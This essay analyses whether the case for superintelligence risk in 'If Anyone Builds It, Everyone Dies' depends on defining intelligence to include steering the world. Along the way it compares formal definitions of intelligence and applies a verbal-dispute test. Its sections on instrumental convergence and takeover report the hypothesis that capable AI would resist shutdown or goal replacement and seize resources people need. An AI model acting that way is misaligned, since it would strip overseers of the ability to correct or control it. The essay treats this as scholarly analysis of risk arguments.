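# Does intelligence include steering the world? How to judge whether the case for superintelligence risk rests on a definition

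## The disputed definition and the background needed to judge it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on how to control very capable AI. Its thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence is an AI better than the best humans at every, or nearly every, mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence. To make their case, they first have to explain what they mean by "intelligence", and some critics think this explanation already assumes their conclusion.

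### The definition and the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering it," in a passage that Steven Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes at length. They define predicting as anticipating a sight or sound before it arrives, and steering as finding actions that bring about a chosen outcome. For a driver going to the airport, expecting a light to turn yellow is predicting, and finding a series of turns that ends at the airport is steering. Finding the nerve signals that make her arms turn the wheel is also steering, at a lower level.

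Yudkowsky and Soares's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online resources, uses the example of engines to explain why intelligence can be defined by the work it does. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but all of them are engines because they turn some other kind of energy into motion. On the same principle, anything that does the work of intelligence counts as intelligent. The stock market does some of that work when it predicts short-term share prices, and Stockfish, a chess program, does some when it steers a board towards checkmate.

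They separate prediction from steering because they think the two respond differently to improvement. Two excellent predictors with the same information will make much the same predictions, since there is only one reality to check them against, but two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war will still want different outcomes. "Accuracy converges; steering does not", they write. They think more computing power and data may correct a system's mistaken predictions, but they do not expect this to automatically correct a system that is steering toward the wrong outcome.

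The argument then runs roughly as follows. Physics allows machines to surpass human brains at prediction and steering, and companies are trying to build machines that do. Engineers grow these systems through an automatic training process instead of designing their parts, so nobody can read off or precisely set what a system will aim at. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks will make it persistently pursue some ends, and these will not be the ones its makers had in mind. A superintelligence could achieve nearly any such ends better by taking the resources that people need to live, and it would win the conflict that followed.

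In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another of the online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares assign these steps to chapters. They argue in Chapter 3 that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, in Chapter 4 that those ends would be unintended, in Chapter 5 that our resources would serve those ends, and in Chapter 6 that the machines could take those resources. Other readers divide the argument differently. Adler finds three main claims, while *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) offers a reading with four, the first being that current techniques can reach superintelligence. On each of these readings, the conclusion follows only if every claim is true.

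The thesis is narrower than the title may suggest. As Adler points out, Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for superintelligence, do not claim to know whether language models will lead to it, and are not describing the danger from existing systems. They are describing a specific hypothetical machine, and their definition of intelligence, which includes steering, is part of that description. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes their definition of a superintelligence as a mind far more capable than any human at almost every kind of "steering and prediction problem" where there is much room to beat human performance.

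### The charge

Neil Chilson criticizes this definition in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review that the magazine Reason published on January 31, 2026. Chilson is head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and, according to Reason's note on him, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission. He quotes the definition with the ending "steering the world", a difference in wording that doesn't change the meaning.

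He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares combine two distinct capacities, understanding and acting, into one concept. If intelligence includes steering, he reasons, then any sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that shapes the world. He argues that the alignment problem, how to get an AI to aim at what people want, should be a hypothesis about how certain kinds of AI might behave, but that the definition has turned it into "a tautology about how all intelligent systems must behave."

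To show that the two capacities are distinct, Chilson gives examples of prediction without steering. An economist can understand markets without directing them. Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take, but it cannot drive the car or clear the traffic. Chilson says steering also requires feedback, memory, actuators (the parts through which a system acts) and persistent goals.

Chilson also complains in the review that the book relies on thought experiments and extrapolations where it needs evidence, and that it simply assumes advanced prediction becomes dangerous agency. This complaint is easy to confuse with the charge that the argument is a tautology. Chilson may be right about the assumption, but it could turn out true or false, and experiments could bear on it, whereas a tautology is true whatever experiments show. Pointing to a dangerous AI might therefore help the book's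 argument a great deal if the trouble is missing evidence, but it would not help if the trouble is in the definition.

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated a dispute over words. In a footnote to the definition, they write that they won't get too hung up on definitions, because if lightning sets the forest around you ablaze, you can't save yourself by defining "fire" to include only man-made infernos. In the online resources, they have "no problem" with other people defining intelligence differently, because "Words are just words." This answers people who dislike their vocabulary, but Chilson objects to what they infer with it, so that objection needs to be considered separately.

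A person can also doubt the definition and still believe in the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the book's thesis is probably true, but he also thinks that steering towards chosen outcomes is a poor model of most of what intelligent people do all day. In his view, they mostly follow habits and let things play out.

### Some logic

A tautology is a sentence that is true because of what its words mean, such as "every widow once had a spouse". It is hard to tell at a glance whether the book's thesis is a tautology, so a simpler case helps.

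Suppose a gardening writer says she will use "pesticide" to mean any substance that kills insects and harms people. This is a stipulative definition, a statement of how an author will use a word. It is neither true nor false, because she has not yet claimed anything about any actual spray.

She then says that a new spray harms people because it is a pesticide. When we ask how she knows that it is a pesticide in her sense, her only reason is that she is convinced it harms people. Her argument is circular because she assumes what she is trying to prove.

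Or suppose she does have evidence, because she has watched the spray kill aphids. Everyone agrees that this makes it a pesticide in the ordinary sense, but she then uses her own definition to conclude that it harms people. This is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses, and it means her conclusion doesn't follow. We can catch it by replacing the word with its full meaning each time it appears. She has support for "This spray kills insects", but she never defended the much larger claim that "Whatever kills insects harms people".

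A toxicology report would support her conclusion in both cases, and her odd definition would then do no harm. So anyone who suspects that an argument relies improperly on a definition should look for something that provides the same kind of support as the report. In this dispute, it would be a bridging premise, the extra claim that gets from "it predicts very well" to "it steers the world", together with any reasons given for believing it.

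### Goals, agents and power

Both sides talk about machines having goals, which is easy to misunderstand. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that when they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They make no claim about feelings. Soares's *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* illustrates this with an example he credits to Yudkowsky. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

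Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to keep working towards an outcome when conditions change or obstacles appear. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue goals. How much an agent can do depends partly on its affordances, which are the actions open to it, such as sending messages, running code or spending money.

The word "tendency" matters here because a system's capacities (what it can do if someone directs it to) differ from its dispositions (what it tends to do). A locksmith has the capacity to burgle every house on her street, but her neighbors trust that she isn't disposed to. "It steers well" could describe either a capacity or a disposition.

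Yudkowsky and Soares think that in very capable AI, skill at long tasks and persistence in pursuing them will arrive together. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that to finish a long task when plans keep going wrong, a system needs both general skill at getting around obstacles and a disposition to keep going. Soares makes the same point in Yascha Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. He says many people expect AI to get good at long projects while staying as tool-like as it seems now, as though these were independent variables, but he thinks they are "basically one variable". He compares this to wanting a chess program that wins its games but still throws its queen away. Chilson lists persistent goals among the things that steering requires beyond prediction, which leaves open the possibility that a builder could leave them out.

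The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, comes up constantly in this literature. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Mowshowitz notes that the book argues for the idea without using the term. In one of the book's examples, a driver ends up at the supermarket. This is a success if she wanted groceries and a failure if she was trying to reach an emergency room, and you can't tell which from her skill at the wheel. The thesis concerns what is possible. It gives no reason by itself to think that an AI's goals will probably be bad, so the book supports that claim with facts about training.

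Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means. MIRI made this claim long before the book. In its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), the institute saw no reason to expect artificial agents to share the human lust for power, but added that "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources", and credited the point to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro. *The Problem* extends the reasoning to survival. A machine that is switched off cannot work towards its goal, so a capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct. It likewise has a reason to stop people from replacing its goal.

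Philosophers treat this argument as conditional. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review it under the name "the Problem of Power-Seeking" and present it as holding "under certain assumptions". One condition is that the system has goals. Instrumental convergence concerns what such a system has reason to do. It does not establish whether a system that predicts superbly will have goals, which is the point on which Chilson and the authors disagree.

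### How a language model learns

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as billions of random numbers called weights. In pretraining, engineers feed it text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). An algorithm then slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Pretraining takes months and covers trillions of words, and the score depends only on prediction. Next comes reinforcement learning, where the score depends on what the output achieves. In one version, people give answers a thumbs up or down, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answers they liked more likely. In another, which Soares describes to Mounk, developers give the model a problem, have it write out many different chains of reasoning, check which ones got closer to a solution,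 and reinforce whatever in the weights produced those. Developers can train a model in the same way on longer tasks, such as repairing a program until its tests pass.

Nobody writes an AI's finished weights or can read them as a programmer reads code, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they call AI "grown, not crafted". Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) relays their comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that this worries them because developers can select for outward behaviour, such as answers that people approve of, but cannot directly install the motive they want behind it.

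Chilson's picture of language models as "prediction without steering" is based mostly on pretraining. The authors' claims about wanting depend much more on reinforcement learning, because that is when an algorithm starts to favour whatever gets results.

### The questions to answer

Judging the charge fairly requires settling several questions in order, because the later ones are hard to state properly until the earlier ones are answered.

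1. Which definition of intelligence does the argument use? Researchers have proposed several, some of them with formulas, and they do not all give action the same place.
2. Does the definition already contain the conclusion, or do the authors argue separately for the step from intelligence to danger?
3. Do "intelligence" and "steering" keep one meaning from the first premise to the last?
4. Does very good prediction require steering? The authors say that it does, because good predictions take planning and experiments. Chilson replies that a system unable to run experiments will merely predict less well.
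5. How do actual AI systems behave, including the language models that Chilson says have no goals and no ability to act?
6. Could engineers build a machine that understands a great deal and does not act?
7. Does skill at steering give power over the world, or would markets, institutions and sheer unpredictability hold a superintelligence in check, as Chilson expects?
8. What does the choice of definition change in estimates of the risk, and in the rules that governments might write?

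## Identifying which definition of intelligence an argument uses

Experts have defined intelligence in dozens of ways. One collection has about seventy definitions, and Notes from the Circus, a newsletter sceptical of much AI commentary, remarks that no two of them quite agree. The newsletter also complains that when podcast guests warn that superintelligent AI will be much smarter than we are and will stand to us as we stand to animals, the host never asks what "smarter" means.

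Most of the relevant definitions of intelligence measure success at reaching goals, accuracy of prediction, efficiency of learning, or results on a battery of tests. To tell which one an argument uses, it helps to ask what the definition measures, whether a system has to act to score well, and who supplies the goal.

### Achieving goals

The best-known formal definition comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They looked for what experts' informal definitions had in common and put it in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

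They make this precise by imagining an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Since an environment can reward anything, a tester can set any goal without explaining it in words, much as a trainer teaches a dog tricks with treats.

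The agent's score is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1, because Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
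- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count for more.

Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest descriptions of 10 bits and 13 bits. Their weights would be 1/1,024 and 1/8,192. An agent that collected half the possible reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one would score four times as much as an agent that collected all the reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one.

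This is why Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, "very low". It plays superb chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher, because it would learn easy patterns in a huge number of environments.

This definition includes acting, but only in a weak sense, because any output counts as an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. The guess is the player's action, although it has no effect on the coins. A pure forecaster therefore fits the definition, as an agent whose actions are forecasts. The formula doesn't require an "agent" to be a machine at large in the world.

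The definition requires a goal. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without one, but they say that nobody could observe this intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. The goal comes from outside the agent, through the reward, so their ideal agent is rather different from the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. An AI that pursued a goal of its own and ignored rewards would do badly in most environments and get a low score. A high score shows that a system can pursue whatever the environment rewards, but it is little evidence of what the system would pursue without rewards.

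Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that this "is not straightforward". A deeper problem is that the weights depend on the programming language (strictly, the reference machine) chosen for the descriptions, because that choice affects their length. Legg and Hutter expected the choice to matter little for reasonable machines. Hibbard (2008) showed that their measure is biased unless something constrains the choice, and Notes from the Circus describes a more damaging 2015 result by Jan Leike and Hutter. With an awkward enough reference machine, the theoretically perfect agent scores near the bottom of the scale, and an agent that does nothing can score near the top.

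*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but objects to giving simpler environments any extra weight.

These objections are serious for anyone who wants to say that one system is twice as intelligent as another. They weaken the case for superintelligence risk much less, because a system that does better than another in every environment gets the higher score whatever the weights are. The book's superintelligence comes close to that, since it outdoes humans at almost every kind of problem.

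Yudkowsky proposed his own measure a year after Legg and Hutter, in the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which already describes a powerful intelligence as one that will "steer reality" towards outcomes it prefers. To calculate the measure, you rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences, count those at least as good as the actual outcome, and divide by the total. The smaller this fraction, the smaller the target the system hit. The score in bits is the number of times you would have to halve the full set of outcomes to get a set that small.

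Suppose a driver meets ten forks and can turn left or right at each. There are 1,024 possible routes, and only one ends at the airport. If she gets there, her outcome is in the best 1 of 1,024, and she scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is ten 2s multiplied together. If eight of the routes had ended at the airport, she would have scored only 7 bits.

You can't compute this number without knowing what she wanted. If she was trying to reach the coast, arriving at the airport might score zero. The measure also requires acting in a much fuller sense than Legg and Hutter's does, because it depends on what happened in the world.

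This measure does not separate a system's skill from its affordances, the actions open to it. One reader of the post imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about many unlikely things that Einstein could not, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Another reader imagined a vast mind running on a disk with sensors and a power supply but no way to affect anything outside. It would score zero because it could not steer anything.

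Bits are also a poor measure of danger. As another reader pointed out, an AI whose only goal is to stop a particular coin from landing heads can never score more than about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and surrounds the sun with machinery to keep checking that the coin is gone.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which depends on the resources a solution takes and the range of problems a system can handle, not only on bits.

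*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or instrumental intelligence. This definition measures reasoning rather than results, so it avoids the problem of the mind on the disk. That mind could be brilliant, able to work out a perfect plan even with no means of carrying it out.

A plan needs a goal, which someone or something must supply, but Bostrom's definition allows any goal. His examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating digits of pi forever. His predictions about what a superintelligence would do are about agents that already have final goals. The definition describes how well those agents pursue their goals, and the goals are a further assumption.

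People on both sides of the dispute about risk define intelligence in terms of attaining goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker does so, for example, even though he thinks fears of superintelligence are misguided.

### Predicting

To measure prediction, we need a way to grade someone who says "80 percent". The obvious method, giving a forecaster as many points as the probability she put on whatever happened, rewards her for exaggerating her confidence.

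Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% each day. If she says 80%, she gets 0.8 points on the four days in five when it rains and 0.2 points on the dry day, which averages 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If she claims to be certain of rain, she gets a full point on the rainy days and nothing on the dry one, which averages 0.80. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does the same calculation but mistakenly leaves out the second term, giving 0.64 for the honest answer. Exaggerating scores higher with either figure.

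The logarithmic score fixes this by scoring the forecaster on the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and all others are negative. If she believes rain is 80% likely and says so, she scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it doesn't, which averages about −0.50. If she claims 99% instead, she scores −0.01 if it rains but −4.61 if it doesn't, and the average drops to about −0.93.

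| What she says | Average under the linear score | Average under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares point to a second advantage of the logarithm: the forecaster's total score is the same whether we ask one big question or two small ones. Suppose she gives an 80% chance of rain and, if it rains, a 50% chance of wind, which implies a 40% chance of both. If both happen, the two separate forecasts score −0.223 and −0.693, which add up to −0.916, the same score as the combined forecast. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the logarithm is the only rule that rewards honesty and has this property.

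AI developers use this rule to score language models in pretraining, so it is more than a theoretical ideal.

To be scored, a forecaster only has to state a probability. She doesn't have to bring about any outcome, and nobody has to give her a goal, although somebody does have to choose the questions. A person could be excellent at predicting rain and hopeless at predicting share prices, so calling someone "good at predicting" always leaves open what they are good at predicting.

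### Why Yudkowsky and Soares split intelligence in two

Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because they expect good predictors to agree with one another, while good steerers may still want different outcomes. This is because a forecaster's log score depends only on her probabilities and what happens, but the driver's 10 bits also depended on where she wanted to go.

The book's supplement uses an example of two people ordering pizza. Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If a pineapple pizza arrives, Bob has steered well and Alice has steered badly. Making them both better at ordering pizza won't make them order the same one.

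Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter, meaning a setting that nothing else in the theory fixes. But they think the skills of good steering can be much the same for everyone, since a driving instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will go. They also appeal to a theorem in decision theory that separates an efficient agent's beliefs from its preferences.

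This is why Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect more data and computing power to correct a wrong destination, though these may correct a wrong prediction. The log score automatically penalizes bad predictions. To correct a destination, developers would need a way to score the destination itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares say a system could game any simple score.

This is a good argument against the hope that an AI will come to aim at the right things simply by becoming smart enough. But it assumes that the system is steering toward some goal, and gives no reason to think that a superb forecaster has one. The argument also bears on Chilson's complaint that the book merges understanding with acting. Yudkowsky and Soares do call both "intelligence", but they need to keep the two apart here because the argument depends on improvement affecting prediction and steering differently.

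### Learning new skills

A system can be very good at something because its makers gave it enormous amounts of practice. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this is skill, and that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but he summarizes each task's contribution like this:

(skill × generalization) ÷ (priors + experience)

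Skill is how well the system ends up performing. Generalization is how far the final test departs from what would have been enough in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Chollet weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same new game. Both began with a tenth of the information needed for a solution. The first had to take in another four tenths, while the second, a slower learner, took in nine tenths. Each system's score is the same numerator divided by its total information, which is 0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task. If the test contains nothing new, the generalization term is zero and both systems score zero, however well they play. Developers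 therefore can't get a high score just by giving a system more practice.

Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the "skill program" it produces. A finished program that plays one game is a skill program, and in his view the intelligence belongs to the process that made it.

His original test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three worked examples, infers the rule, and draws the answer for a new grid. Acting is again part of the definition only in that the test-taker must give a response. The evaluator chooses the tasks and decides how much each is worth. Chollet assumes that the system aims to do well and says that he doesn't try to model why. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise finds that his definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals. It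 also warns that the tests might measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

The tests have since come closer to measuring steering. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a newer version made up of games that require planning and adaptation in new and ambiguous situations. A system can now lose points for planning badly, though the games still supply the objective.

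Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether a universal scale of intelligence makes sense. He thinks intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that the tasks humans care about are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. This doesn't rule out superintelligence, because he allows that machines could generalize better than people do, or over a broader range. But anyone who uses his definition has to say which range of tasks they mean.

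### Passing a battery of tests

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." A more careful modern version of this approach, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human abilities, and adapts the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people.

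"A Definition of AGI" divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for storing long-term memories.

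The 57% figure is now old. In August 2026, the web page where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still gave scores for only those two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the published scores. On a composite index of benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162.5. That index uses a different scale, so we can't convert this gain into a new percentage.

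The battery gives steering very little weight. Planning, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as "devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal", is worth 1%. Their sample question asks for a 14-day trip to three European cities that includes meeting a friend on certain days. The tester supplies the goal, and the system only has to write an itinerary. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

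They also define separately several things that people often bundle with general intelligence. They define a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, and a "self-sustaining AI" as one that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say that such systems could arrive before or after general intelligence does. With these definitions, whether a generally intelligent AI will defend its own existence is plainly a question about the world, which the definition of "intelligence" can't settle.

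The paper's definition isn't used only by people who think AI is safe. Stephen Omohundro co-wrote the paper, and his point that more resources help with nearly any goal holds whether or not intelligence includes having goals.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, but they care about the engine's parts. Yudkowsky and Soares count anything that produces motion as an engine, whatever is inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare overall intelligence to horsepower, which the engine's weakest parts limit. They warn that a total score can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired if it can't form new memories.

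### Rating the same three systems

Applying all four definitions to the same systems makes their disagreements easier to see. The table rates a weather program that only prints the probability of rain, the chess program Stockfish, and the stock market. For Stockfish, it substitutes Legg and Hutter's verdict on Deep Blue. The other ratings are rough judgments based on the definitions, since nobody has assessed these systems under all four.

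| | Achieving goals | Predicting | Learning new skills | Battery of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather program | Very low across many environments; no effect on the weather | High, for rain | Low once training ends | Near zero |
| Stockfish | Very high in chess; very low across many environments | Good on who will win a chess game; nothing elsewhere | Very low, since it is a finished skill program | Near zero |
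| Stock market | Unclear, because it has no obvious destination | High, for short-term share prices | Unclear, because the traders do the learning | It can't take the tests |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the stock market to show that prediction doesn't need anything like a brain. Today's price for Microsoft stock is a decent guide to tomorrow's, because anyone who spots an error can get rich by trading on it until the error disappears. Warren Buffett out-predicted the market on Bank of America, making twelve billion dollars in six years from his investment, but almost nobody can do that for most companies.

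We can rate the market highly for prediction without deciding what it is trying to do. The first definition is harder to apply, because traders have goals but it is hard to name an outcome that the market as a whole works towards. By contrast, it is easy to say where Stockfish is steering, because whatever its human opponent tries, the game ends with Stockfish delivering checkmate.

Stockfish also shows that steering needn't be frightening. It steers chess games better than any human but affects nothing else. The book's definition of intelligence would cover Stockfish, but the argument depends on steering that is both very good and very broad, which is why the book includes breadth in its definition of a superintelligence.

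Yudkowsky and Soares use the first two columns of the table together. Chilson's examples, the economist and Google Maps, belong in the second column. Both would score high on prediction and low or zero on steering, so they are fair examples of what he means by understanding. They don't show that the book's definition is mistaken, because Yudkowsky and Soares would give them the same scores.

The same check works on evidence. Someone who cites GPT-5's 57% to show that AI is getting close to human intelligence is using the definition in the last column, where skill at planning could account for only one of those points. If they then talk about machines that outmanoeuvre humanity, they have switched definitions and need further evidence about steering.

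## Checking whether the conclusion is already in the definition

Chilson says the book's definition of intelligence turns the danger into a tautology. We can check this by writing the argument as numbered premises, deleting the word "intelligence", and seeing what people still disagree about. If the danger comes only from the definition, they should have nothing left to argue about.

### How to delete a word

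The philosopher David Chalmers explains this method in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starting with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? If "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, he does. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, he doesn't, because the squirrel always faces the trunk, and therefore the man.

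People who argue about this agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. Chalmers calls their argument a verbal dispute, one that arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means.

It can be hard to say exactly what a word means, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't require it, the "method of elimination":

1. Ban the suspicious word, along with its obvious synonyms.
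2. Using the remaining words, look for a sentence that the two sides still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. It is part of the dispute if agreeing on it, either way, would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question.
3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't find one, it probably was.

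Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, dropping the word "planet" leaves them little, if anything, to disagree about.

Chalmers has a shortcut for questions like "What is freedom?" Suppose one person says freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says it is the ability to originate your own choices. We can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂, then ask whether the two people disagree about anything else, such as whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂.

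The test can fail when a language has no other words for what the banned word expresses. If "good" were the only moral word in English, people who banned it couldn't state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. This isn't a problem for "intelligence", since we have plenty of other words for what intelligent systems do.

This test is worth applying carefully because, as Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

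Yudkowsky recommended almost the same test in 2008, in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He named it after Taboo, a game where you might have to get your partner to say "baseball" without using words like "bat" or "hit". One of his examples is artificial intelligence. He guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if you asked them whether we'll have it in thirty years. But they may expect quite different things, which you could find out by asking them to describe what they expect to see without using the term or words like "think".

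In *Arguing "By Definition"*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky warns that people say "X, by definition, is a Y" when they are trying to sneak in a connotation that the definition doesn't contain. Chilson is in effect accusing him of ignoring his own advice. Yudkowsky could have made this mistake despite knowing about it, and he can hardly object to having his argument checked for it.

### The argument without "intelligence"

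If we ban "intelligence", "smart" and "superintelligence", the book's argument comes down to four premises:

- (a) Some AI systems will predict the world better than people do.
- (b) These systems will steer towards outcomes.
- (c) Those outcomes will not be ours.
- (d) The systems will prevail against people who resist.

If all four are true, people will lose control of the future to machines that are aiming at something else. To conclude that everyone will die, we also have to read (c) as Yudkowsky and Soares do, to mean that the machines will aim at outcomes they could best achieve by taking the resources we need to live. An AI that aimed for slightly more parks than we want would also be aiming at a different outcome from ours, but it wouldn't be a catastrophe.

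Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, divides the argument in a similar way. Grace begins with "superhuman" systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Her first premise is that these systems will probably be goal-directed, the second that their goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and the third that they could take control of the future.

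Grace doesn't treat goal-directedness as part of being superhuman. She lists three reasons people give for expecting superhuman systems to be goal-directed: it would make them more useful to their buyers, training might produce it by accident, and a system with some goals might become more consistent in pursuing them. She then looks for weaknesses in these reasons. Her version shows that the case for risk can be stated without including steering in any definition.

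Sentence (b) is still in dispute. Chilson writes in Reason that language models "do not optimize toward goals", so he rejects (b) for the best-known AI systems. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post about the book, grants that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, which is close to granting (d). But it questions whether we should reason about AI as having agency and preferences at all, so its objection is also to (b).

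Chalmers's shortcut gives the same result. We can use intelligence₁ to mean prediction alone and intelligence₂ to mean prediction plus steering. Chilson and the authors can agree that Google Maps has some intelligence₁ and can't steer a car. They still disagree about whether developers who keep building systems with more intelligence₁ will end up building ones with intelligence₂. Unlike the two sides in the squirrel dispute, they expect different things to happen.

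### What the definition supplies

Chilson is right that the book's definition merges (a) and (b). Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as an intelligence that far exceeds any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem. So anyone who says that superintelligence is coming is asserting (a) and at least part of (b), perhaps without noticing that these are separate claims.

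The definition covers only part of (b) because it measures skill. A system that meets the definition is able to steer, but (b) says that the systems will actually do so, which also requires a disposition to steer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine, and a car's engine is still an engine when the car is parked. Likewise, a system could be better than any general at planning campaigns but plan one only when asked.

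Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill this gap with a separate claim. In the resources for Chapter 3 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that giving AIs impressive enough abilities "will tend to cause the AIs to want things." This is a claim about cause and effect, and "tend to" allows for exceptions, so it isn't true by definition in the way that "bachelors are unmarried" is.

Part of the support for the claim is an argument from evolution. *The Road to Wanting* contrasts thermostats with wasps, which can deal with a much wider range of problems, and explains why evolution keeps producing animals that behave as though they want things. Whether or not this is convincing, it is an argument about how minds come to be and doesn't rely on the definition.

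Grace imagines a robot that might get results without wanting much. It runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North", which together reliably keep a house tidy. But it wouldn't look for strange new ways to get the house tidy, or try to make itself more devoted to tidiness. If she is right that such systems are possible, then (b) has to mean more than "these systems will get things done" to support the rest of the argument.

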